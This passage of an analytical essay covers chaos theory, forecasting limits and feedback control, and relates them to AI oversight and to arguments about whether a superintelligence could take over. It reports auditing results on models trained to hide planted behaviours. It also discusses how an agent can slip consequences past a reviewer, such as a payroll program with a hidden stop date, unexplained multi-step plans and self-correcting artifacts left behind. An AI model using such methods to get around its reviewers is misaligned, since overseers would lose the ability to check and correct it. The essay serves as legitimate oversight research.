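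These rates probably understate what a determined auditor could do, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had little time. But they may overstate how easily an auditor would find a behavior nobody had planted, because the investigator was told there was something to find and had ten guesses.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the trainers had instilled the behavior. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession, and 82.6% of the time on those with stronger training. For models that had learned from conversations, the same tool helped only modestly, and the benefit largely disappeared with the stronger training. One possible reason is that the documents stated the behavior explicitly, so the model could repeat the description when it continued a text, while the conversations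 only showed the behavior.

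## How far chaos limits forecasting

An auditor with more time or better tools might find a behavior that trainers have hidden in a model, because the behavior is already there. More time and better tools help much less in forecasting a chaotic system, because any error in measuring its starting state grows exponentially.

### Error growth and the forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error $d$. After a time $t$ the error has grown to about $d\,e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, depends on the system and not on the forecaster. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance $a$, it lasts for a time

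$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{d}$$

Forecast time grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the growth of error as ignorance moving left through the digits of a number. A tenfold improvement supplies one more correct digit, and correct digits are lost at a steady rate.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper on how far ahead superintelligent machines could predict, gives the example of an object whose position in meters is calculated each second by squaring its previous position and subtracting 1.9. If the forecaster's first measurement is off by $10^{-10}$ meters, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to only 74 seconds, about four seconds per extra digit.

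The formula also shows how long a forecasting advantage lasts. If an agent and its reviewer use the same model, but the agent's measurement has error $d_A$ and the reviewer's has error $d_R$, the agent's forecasts stay useful for longer by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{d_R}{d_A}$$

After that, neither can forecast the details. Extra computing power helps the agent solve the equations more accurately, but it does not improve the agent's initial measurement.

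### Pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the horizon for a simplified pinball table. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L = 5$ cm from the others. Imagine two parallel paths toward a disk, a tiny distance $d_0$ apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at points where the slope differs by an angle of at least $d_0/R$, and they bounce off with twice that angle between them. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

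$$d_1 \geq 2L \cdot \frac{d_0}{R} = 5d_0$$

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply it by at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about 4.3, bounces. A camera accurate to a ten-millionth of a meter would allow a forecast of seven or eight bounces, and one accurate to the width of an atom would allow nearly 12.

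Heninger thinks that no intelligence could predict more than about 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. He probably overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the principle would allow an error as small as about $10^{-17}$ meters, ten million times smaller than an atom, although vibrations in the disks would limit precision long before that. But even this precision would raise the limit only to about 22 bounces, so his conclusion hardly changes.

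### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that the weather on a particular day can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Small errors double faster in recent models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours for several machine-learning models. At that rate, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by about five days.

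In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that the limit might be absolute. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so $\lambda$ is not constant and each further improvement in measurement buys less time than the one before. Suppose that uncertainty about eddies of one size takes a time $\tau$ to spread to eddies twice as large. In a standard theory of turbulence, this time shrinks to about 63% of its previous value whenever the size halves. Even a forecaster who measured infinitely small eddies would then gain no more than

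$$\tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) \approx 2.7\,\tau$$

Lorenz's model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, as he later acknowledged. Vonich and Hakim summarize estimates from fuller models, which put the limit on forecasting somewhat later. Cutting the errors in today's starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations with a perfect model and almost perfect starting data, errors leveled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

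Machine learning has improved forecasts within the limit. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, describe AI models as excelling at forecasts of up to 15 days. Vonich and Hakim went further, claiming that the atmosphere may be predictable for a month. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting data until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

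Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim meant them to prove that there are starting data good enough for a month-long forecast. But the adjustments might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same data to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

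Their later work makes this worry more serious. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they had adjusted only the starting data. They also tried accepting changes to the starting data only if they helped both models. On one standard measure, the new data alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, compared with 79% without that condition, so much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. They now say that they cannot tell where real correction ends and overfitting begins, and that this casts doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result.

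AI models may also be poorly suited to testing Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the models they tested reproduced the rapid early growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Some showed no such growth, and in others it came only from numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four newer models. Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that small-scale errors might have little effect on large weather patterns could be right, but models that don't reproduce the rapid growth of those errors cannot test it.

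Forecasters can predict averages further ahead than the weather on a particular day. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* describes a system that corrects the errors of existing models and improves forecasts for two to six weeks ahead. It predicts whether a week will be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than normal, but cannot predict whether it will snow on a particular day. Judah Cohen, one of the researchers, calls its accuracy modest. AI has so far brought forecasters closer to the two-week limit for particular days and improved their forecasts of averages beyond it, but nobody has shown that the limit itself has moved.

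### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

If people and companies are as hard to forecast as the weather, a very intelligent AI system might gain little from planning far ahead. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They were answering the fear that an AI system with long-term goals of its own could outwit humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many skills, including engineering and hacking.

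The argument starts from the premise that cognitive skill brings diminishing returns as the forecasting horizon lengthens. At short range, a sophisticated forecast easily beats a rule of thumb that needs only limited skill. Its errors grow with the horizon until it does no better than the rule of thumb. The claim about companies and countries is only that they are sensitive to small differences in a similar way to chaotic systems, not that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

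They infer from this that AI's largest gains will not be in long-term strategy. An AI engineer would be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive might be only slightly better, if at all. They count a goal as short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

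The remaining premise is that an AI system with long-term goals would compete against people who have their own AI engineers and advisors, whose goals are only short-term, rather than against the humans of today. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI staff. If extra intelligence adds little to strategy, the human-led firm has nearly all the benefits of AI and can compete.

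This argument's definition of a short-term goal is a problem because the payroll program fits it. The reviewer can run the program and judge it on delivery, yet it has a consequence on 31 March that only its author expects. A reader who commented on the essay objected separately that science and engineering also need long-term plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

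As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of two points.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
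| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but score lower on these tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a large company, boards would choose chief executives from the top 0.1% of scorers, and they plainly do not.

The figures have other explanations. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) points out that a board may also want qualities such as charisma. If it has to trade some intelligence for charisma, chief executives will score lower than doctors even if intelligence is useful in both jobs. Medical schools also select for doing well on tests. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, which counts against the argument if larger firms involve longer plans and more people. The differences in the table are also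 small compared with the gap between people and the AI systems Barak and Edelman are willing to imagine.

Another reason they expected AI to do best at short tasks was that it is hard to train on long ones. If a system is rewarded only at the end, and each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of failure per step, only about one attempt in 150 would get through 500 steps. As they noted, this kind of training had worked mainly in games by 2022. Developers have since used it widely to train language models, and AI agents now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours.

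The obstacle to training was evidently less serious than it looked. But a programming task that takes all day is still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, because tests can show whether the code works. An agent can also run the code as it goes and fix what fails, which a company cannot do with a ten-year strategy. Progress on such tasks is therefore evidence against what Barak and Edelman expected of training, but it doesn't settle whether AI would be much better than people at long-term strategy.

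### Headroom above human ability

A year later, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts used chaos theory to question a broader assumption. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), they write that people often assume there is "ample headroom" above human ability, so that a superintelligence could far outperform people at almost everything.

AI Impacts explains headroom with three games. Tic-tac-toe has none because people already play it perfectly. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, planning several bounces ahead is too hard for any intelligence to do well, so the ceiling is low and a superintelligence would soon reach it. The same reasoning counts against stories in which an AI system sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe with one remark to its operator, because the outcome would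 depend on something chaotic somewhere in the chain.

Heninger and Johnson qualify their argument by noting that a chaotic system's statistics may be predictable even when nobody can predict its behavior in detail, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. Good rules of thumb are also hard to discover and use. AI Impacts therefore modifies Barak and Edelman's premise, arguing that the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall as the horizon lengthens, but that each further gain in intelligence brings a smaller benefit.

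How long chaos takes to matter also varies enormously. AI Impacts estimates that chaos in parts of the human brain prevents detailed prediction more than a second ahead, which might make people harder to manipulate. Slow movements of rock deep in the Earth may be chaotic too, but errors in forecasting them would probably take more than 100,000 years to grow much, so chaos doesn't prevent forecasts over a human lifetime. Many systems people care about, such as markets, have so many interacting parts that it is hard to prove whether they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system, or steer it.

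AI Impacts concludes that humans with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence. Chaos makes the gap in ability smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero. Even a small gap can be enough to win. *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, which is more skeptical of superintelligence, concedes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading.

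### Whether the argument proves too much

A common reply to arguments from chaos is that they would also rule out things people have already done, such as running railways and eradicating smallpox. These arguments hold that a superintelligence could not plan well enough to overpower humanity, because planning requires prediction and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable. The same reasoning would apply equally to human planning.

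The reply works against anyone who thinks chaos makes effective planning impossible. It is weaker against Barak and Edelman, who agree that people plan successfully and doubt only that AI would do it much better. But their comparison holds only if people have already found most of what is predictable about companies and countries. Chaos theory cannot show this. At best it gives an upper limit on prediction, and someone still has to measure how far below that limit people are.

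Cohen told CBS News that when he was in graduate school, weather forecasts had no accuracy by the third day. Today they are often useful for seven to ten days. The two-week limit was much the same then as now, but forecasts fell so far short of it that better computers could still improve them. Forecasters have since closed much of that gap. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the limit for company strategy, and it seems unlikely that people are already near it.

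Heninger considers the objection for pinball, since some people are clearly much better at it than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so they mostly avoid the disks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that this concedes the main point. The limit of 12 bounces applies to forecasts of the ball's path, and Heninger has not shown any limit on a player's score.

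He had moved from one to the other by assuming that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. The other versions of the argument also assume that an agent has to forecast a consequence to bring it about. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* treats greater intelligence as a greater ability to predict the future and choose actions accordingly, and Barak and Edelman treat strategy as a matter of predicting what an action will lead to. The payroll programmer did not have to forecast the stop to bring it about, and would know about it just as well if its date were ten years away.

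## Controlling a system that cannot be forecast

The payroll programmer decided on the stop before delivery and then left the program alone. An agent can also bring about a distant consequence by repeatedly measuring a system and making small corrections. This can work even in a chaotic system, because a small deliberate push grows as fast as a small error does.

### Von Neumann and the weather

People who make this point often quote some version of a line attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) attributes this wording to him and dates it to about 1950. *Unstable Quotes* (Today in Science History) traces it to the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* and explains that Dyson was describing a talk he remembered from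 Princeton, not quoting it. *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), by Freeman's son George Dyson, prints a slightly different version as a quotation from 1948.

The exact words are therefore doubtful, but the idea was von Neumann's. George Dyson also quotes a letter in which von Neumann argued that the most conspicuous weather begins in unstable situations, and that people could control or at least steer these situations with "perfectly practical amounts of energy".

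Freeman Dyson thought this was a mistake. In a passage that Dubé and Després quote, he wrote that small disturbances of a chaotic motion lead only to other chaotic motions, not to a stable and predictable one. That is a fair description of *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts once and leaves the result alone. Dyson's objection does not apply to *closed-loop* control, in which the controller measures the system repeatedly and chooses each push based on the latest measurement. But hardly anyone had shown how to do this in a chaotic system before 1990.

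### Small errors and small pushes

The difference is easiest to see in the logistic map, a formula that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Biologists have used it as a simple model of a population, with $x$ as a fraction of the largest possible population and $r$ as a growth rate. At $r = 3.9$ the sequence is chaotic. Errors grow by about 64% per step on average, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.49. A forecast that starts with an error of $10^{-10}$ therefore fails after about

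$$\frac{1}{0.49}\ln\frac{1}{10^{-10}} \approx 47 \text{ steps}$$

By the same arithmetic, a deliberate push of $10^{-10}$ can completely change where the system is 47 steps later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* calls chaotic systems "steerable systems" for this reason. Another commenter replies that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it.

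The reply is correct for a single push. An agent must know the current state to within about $10^{-10}$ to choose a push that will have the desired effect 47 steps later, the same precision it would need to forecast that far. But an agent that can push again at every step only has to predict what its next push will do.

### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are cycles that the system would repeat forever if it were exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. The simplest is a fixed point, a state that repeats at every step. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a system on one of these orbits by making small changes to an adjustable parameter, such as $r$ in the logistic map. For a fixed point, the method has five steps:

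1. Find the fixed point from a record of the system's past behavior.
2. Estimate how fast small deviations from it grow, and how far the point itself moves when the parameter changes slightly.
3. Leave the system alone until its state comes close to the fixed point. A chaotic system eventually comes close to every state in its normal range.
4. Change the parameter just enough to cancel the deviation at the next step. In a system with several variables, it is enough to put the state on a path that leads into the point.
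5. Measure again and repeat.

In the logistic map, the fixed point is $x^* = 1 - 1/r$, which is 0.7436 when $r = 3.9$. Write $d_n$ for the deviation from it at step $n$ and $\delta_n$ for the change the controller makes to $r$. For small deviations,

$$d_{n+1} \approx (2 - r)\,d_n + x^*(1 - x^*)\,\delta_n = -1.9\,d_n + 0.1907\,\delta_n$$

Without control, the deviation changes sign and almost doubles at each step. The controller can make the right-hand side zero by choosing

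$$\delta_n = \frac{1.9}{0.1907}\,d_n \approx 9.97\,d_n$$

If $r$ may change by no more than 0.05, the controller can do this only when the state is within $0.05/9.97$, or about 0.005, of the fixed point.

Suppose the state is 0.005 too high. The controller raises $r$ to 3.95 for one step. The next deviation is about −0.0002 rather than zero because the formula ignores terms in $d_n^2$. After one more correction, the deviation is less than a millionth. If the controller had done nothing, the state would have been 0.13 away from its target after five steps.

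The controller doesn't need a very accurate model. If it multiplies the deviation by $k$ instead of 9.97, each deviation is $0.1907k - 1.9$ times the last, so the deviations still shrink for any $k$ between about 4.7 and 15.2. The controller could get $k$ wrong by half and still succeed, whereas a forecaster who got $r$ wrong by one part in ten billion would lose track of the sequence within about 50 steps. Dubé and Després suggest that a bold experimenter could simply adjust the multiplier until control sets in.

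The controller must wait until the state comes close to the fixed point. If the state spent equal time in every part of its range (about 0.10 to 0.98), it would come within 0.005 of the fixed point about once in 90 steps. A controller limited to changes a tenth as large would have to wait about ten times as long. Ott and colleagues derived a similar rule for systems with two variables. For their example, the Hénon map, the rule implies that halving the largest allowed change makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long.

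Noise can also interrupt control. The state stays near the fixed point if random disturbances are always small compared with the region where control works, but an occasional large disturbance pushes the state out of that region, and control cannot resume until the state returns. Ott and colleagues regard the method as effective when the controlled periods last much longer than the interruptions.

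Within a year, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two orbits at will. Ott and colleagues had pointed out that chaos is an advantage because it allows this switching. A small change to a system that already repeats a stable cycle only alters that cycle slightly, while small changes can steer a chaotic system into many different cycles. In a simulation of the logistic map at $r = 3.8$, Dubé and Després held cycles of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps in turn, each for 2,000 steps, without changing $r$ by more than 0.1%.

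*Engineered predictability* means making an outcome reliable by design or correction instead of forecasting what would have happened anyway. The controller in that simulation knew that the map would be repeating a five-step cycle thousands of steps later, although nobody could have forecast the uncontrolled map 100 steps ahead. In the world-model test, a reviewer would have the same model of the map and the same computing power, but would not know which cycle the controller planned to hold. Giving the reviewer the controller's schedule, which is part of the design record, would remove this authorship advantage. The advantage would not last long anyway, because a reviewer watching the numbers would recognize a five-step cycle almost as soon as it began.

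### The price in measurements

Control requires less foresight than a long forecast but needs a steady supply of measurements. Suppose the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in a small interval of width $w$ around the fixed point. One step later the interval is $1.9w$ wide. Changing $r$ by the same amount wherever the state is would move the interval but hardly narrow it. A measurement that supplies $R$ bits can distinguish $2^R$ possibilities, which reduces the width to $1.9w/2^R$. The uncertainty shrinks only if

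$$R > \log_2 1.9 \approx 0.93 \text{ bits per step}$$

This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in several versions around the early 2000s. Under the theorem, no controller can stabilize a linear system if it receives fewer bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the system's growth factors, with one factor for each independent direction in which deviations grow.

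One yes-or-no answer per step is just enough to control the logistic map. If the controller learns whether the state is in the upper or lower half of the interval, its uncertainty halves and then grows by a factor of 1.9, ending at 95% of its previous value. The controller could miss one answer in every 14, because 13 answers divide the uncertainty by 8,192 and 14 steps multiply it by only about 7,990.

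A forecaster needs a similar amount of information but needs all of it at the start. Errors in the uncontrolled map grow by an average of about 0.71 bits per step, so a forecast of 1,000 steps would require knowing the starting state to more than 200 decimal places, far beyond the precision of any instrument. A controller that keeps the map at its fixed point for 1,000 steps uses more information in total, about 930 bits, but never needs a measurement much finer than the small region in which it keeps the map.

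Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, in bits, and compare the largest reduction a controller can achieve with and without looking at the state:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy the controller can achieve without observing the state $X$, and $I(X;C)$ is the information it has gathered about $X$.

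Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot make one position more likely than the other, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is zero. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch is off, which removes one bit of uncertainty, the most the limit allows.

Touchette and Lloyd apply their limit to the method of Ott and colleagues on the logistic map. A controller that changed $r$ without measuring the system's state would add to the uncertainty, since the map is chaotic at every value of $r$ it might choose. It must gather at least enough information to offset the slowest average growth in uncertainty among those values. At $r = 3.9$, uncertainty grows by about 0.71 bits per step on average, but keeping the system at the fixed point takes 0.93 bits per step because deviations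 grow faster there than the average across the map. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe their figure as a lower bound for the method.

The inequality applies to a single action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated control. A more intelligent controller might come closer to these limits by using its measurements better, but to exceed them it would have to take more measurements or gain access to more powerful actions.

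### Spacecraft

Spacecraft provide some of the best physical examples. Dubé and Després recount that Henri Poincaré studied three bodies under gravity and was the first to establish that a system with only a few moving parts can be sensitive to its starting conditions. A spacecraft moving near the Earth and the Moon, or near the Earth and the Sun, is in much the same situation, so small engine firings can greatly change where it ends up.

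NASA launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In 1982 it began moving the spacecraft toward a comet that was not part of the original mission. Controllers used about 15 engine firings and five passes by the Moon, whose gravity supplied much of the change in speed. The last pass was about 120 kilometers above the Moon's surface. In September 1985 ISEE-3 flew through the tail of Comet Giacobini-Zinner, becoming the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

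NASA can say where the James Webb Space Telescope will be years from now mainly because it intends to keep correcting the telescope's orbit. The telescope circles a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, on an unstable orbit where deviations grow by a factor of roughly 2.7 every 23 days. Uncorrected, an error of one meter would become an error of 1,000 kilometers in under a year. Controllers measure the orbit and consider a correction about every three weeks, by which time an error has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5. The corrections are small, adding up to a few meters per second a year for a telescope that travels around the Sun at about 30,000 meters per second.

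### Experiments on weather control

Von Neumann's idea is much less certain to work for the weather itself. Between 1962 and 1981, the American Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft, but researchers never confirmed a robust effect on the storms' strength. A real storm also happens only once, so nobody can see what it would have done without the intervention.

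In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) avoided this problem by using one simulation as "nature" and giving the controller only noisy observations of it. They used Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963, whose path has two loops resembling a butterfly's wings and switches between them at irregular times. They designed the controller to keep nature in one wing.

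Every eight time steps, the controller combined the latest observations with three slightly different estimates of the current state. It then ran a forecast from each estimate. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that did not and used the difference to choose small pushes for the next seven steps. Random pushes of the same size were ineffective.

With forecasts four circuits long, pushes of size 0.05 kept nature in the chosen wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 circuits, in 39 of 40 runs. These pushes were much smaller than the typical error in the controller's estimate of the state, which was 0.32. Pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only 2 runs, and pushes of 0.5 in only 21.

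The controller still had to forecast some way ahead, and it rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about 2.5 circuits. Miyoshi and Sun suggest this is because a switch takes about 2.3 circuits on average, so a shorter forecast shows the switch too late to prevent it. The forecast has to cover the time needed to prevent a switch, but that time doesn't increase with how long the system must stay in the wing.

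Later experiments have used larger models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme events with small pushes even though the controller could observe only part of the system. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) tried a new method on the three-variable test. The method treats the desired future as if it were an observation and calculates the small change to the present that would best agree with it.

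*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied that method to a tropical cyclone in a realistic model of the atmosphere. The controller's time horizon was only one hour. Every hour for 72 hours, it could remove water vapor from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometers of the storm's center. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

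Sawada and colleagues tried six settings, which differed in how many places the controller could change at once. The storm weakened in all but the most restrictive setting. The most effective places to intervene were about 250 kilometers from the center, where drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye. Some interventions could cover less than 1,000 square kilometers at a time, while an earlier study of cooling the ocean needed about 100,000. But even these smaller interventions cut evaporation from the sea surface by roughly 25% to 50%, and their location had to keep changing.

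Sawada and colleagues say they did not set out to show that cyclones are controllable. They have not measured how often the method would succeed. Their controller also had dense, accurate observations and the same model that generated the storm, whereas a real controller's model would contain unknown errors. The correction formula for the logistic map tolerates large model errors, but nobody has shown that weather control would tolerate comparable ones.

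Researchers have also begun using AI weather models, which run much faster than conventional ones, to look for useful interventions. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) applies this approach to rainfall and describes a Japanese research program whose goal is to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. Results that depend on tiny pushes need checking in a conventional model, because the AI models Selz and Craig tested did not reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors.

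Miyoshi and Sun caution that one wing of the butterfly might not be better in every respect, and that any real-world intervention would require social, ethical and legal agreement. Moving heavy rain away from one town may move it to another.

### How long control lasts

These results weaken Barak and Edelman's assumption that long-term strategy depends on forecasting far ahead. An agent that can keep measuring and correcting may need only a series of short forecasts, and Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be much better than people at short tasks. But their human-led firm could use the same AI systems to make its own corrections, so the results do not show that a firm run entirely by AI would win. Measuring a company's position, or knowing which small change will improve it, is also much harder than doing the same in a three-variable model.

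Short feedback loops can favor the less intelligent side. A commenter on the post by Heninger and Johnson argues that someone who knows a lot about a system can make a large difference with one small push, but that controllers who respond quickly can cancel the push with much less intelligence. In the logistic map, for example, if a rival moves the controlled state by 0.003, the ordinary corrections reduce the deviation to less than a ten-millionth within two steps. To have a lasting effect, the rival would have to make a push too large to correct, disable the controller or keep pushing.

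A chaotic system also does not stay under control for long after the corrections stop. Suppose a controller holds the logistic map at its fixed point for a million steps, then stops when the state is only $10^{-10}$ away. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 per step and exceeds 0.005 after 28 steps. The map soon wanders over its whole range again, and the million steps of control make no difference to how long this takes. The Webb telescope would also leave its orbit without corrections, but over months. An agent that wants a chaotic system to stay under control after the agent leaves must therefore leave behind something that can keep making the corrections.

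## Plans and designs that correct their own course

After a reviewer approves an action, the agent can stay and make corrections itself, or it can hand over something that makes them in its absence. The payroll program relies on neither. If another programmer deletes the line with the date while tidying the code, nothing restores it, and nothing unusual happens on 31 March.

### Plans with unfinished steps

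A plan is an artifact too, but its author chooses many of the later steps after the reviewer has approved the first. Suppose an AI agent proposes to convert a firm's payroll records to a new format in June and replace the payroll program in July. The conversion alone costs money and achieves nothing, so the reviewer must judge it by what the agent will do in July. Even a reviewer who knows as much about payroll as the agent may not know which program the agent plans to install.

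Arbital's page on informed oversight gives a simple example of work whose value depends on a continuation that only its author has. The author solves a Sudoku, a grid in which no number may repeat in any row, column or block, and gives a reviewer part of the solution. That part is valuable only if it can be completed. The reviewer can find solutions too, but the puzzle has many, and most of them conflict with the author's part.

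A partly filled Sudoku grid can obey every rule and still be impossible to finish. In a 4×4 grid, suppose the top row has 1, 2, 3 and a blank, and the bottom row has a 4 in the last column. No number repeats, but only a 4 could fill the blank, and that column already has one. This is easy to see in a small grid, and a computer can usually check an ordinary 9×9 grid in under a second. But computer scientists know of no method that stays fast as the grids get larger. If a grid is large enough, its author may be the only one who knows it can be finished, because the author filled it in completely before erasing part of it.

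The reviewer can at least ask for the full solution, which is short and easy to check. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy has no such proof and works only if the firm keeps following it. They contrast this with an AI advisor that recommends selling a product at a loss and can explain its advice by a measurable result, a gain in market share. They compare the executive's strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that is correct only because the player has an answer to every possible reply. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each time, an explanation that covers five replies in a row must include about 24 million lines of play, and one that covers ten must include about 590 trillion.

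Barak and Edelman doubt that plans with long branches of moves and countermoves would help a firm. They expect such plans to be far less useful in the world than in chess, because the world is much less predictable, and they think sensible boards would refuse to follow one blindly. They also consider an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition that it cannot explain. They can't rule out such an AI, but they see no evidence for it in what deep learning has achieved.

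They also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. This is true of a Sudoku, but less clearly so of a strategy whose justification is a vast tree of replies. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a powerful prover can convince a much weaker checker of who would win many games of limited length by answering a series of random questions, without showing the whole tree. But the checker needs an exact statement of the rules, which nobody has for a market.

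Barak and Edelman's doubt about branching plans is most persuasive for an agent that must settle all its moves in advance. An agent that stays in charge can wait for each reply and then respond, like the controller of the logistic map. It cannot tell the reviewer its later steps because it has not chosen them yet, but it may know the aim they will serve. In the world-model test, the reviewer could work out the best continuation for any aim but would have to learn the agent's actual aim from the design record.

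The agent has this advantage as author only while it keeps the same aim. Language models predict their own longer outputs poorly, and a new instance that takes over in July may not know what the first one intended unless someone kept a record.

### Systems that return to a target

An agent that leaves has to rely on the artifact to correct its own course. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a general account of systems that can do this, called *optimizing systems*. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. People can "tip the world into such a basin and then let go".

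One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running, and the program will still arrive at the same answer. Near the answer, each step multiplies the error by about 0.984, so the error halves about every 43 steps. Unlike in a chaotic system, the starting state hardly matters, as long as it is in the basin. Flint accepts any number as a guess, but not every number is in the basin. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 produces larger and larger numbers.

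Builders with a blueprint are another optimizing system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because pushing one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not chaotic in this way, but it is not an optimizing system either, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a push.

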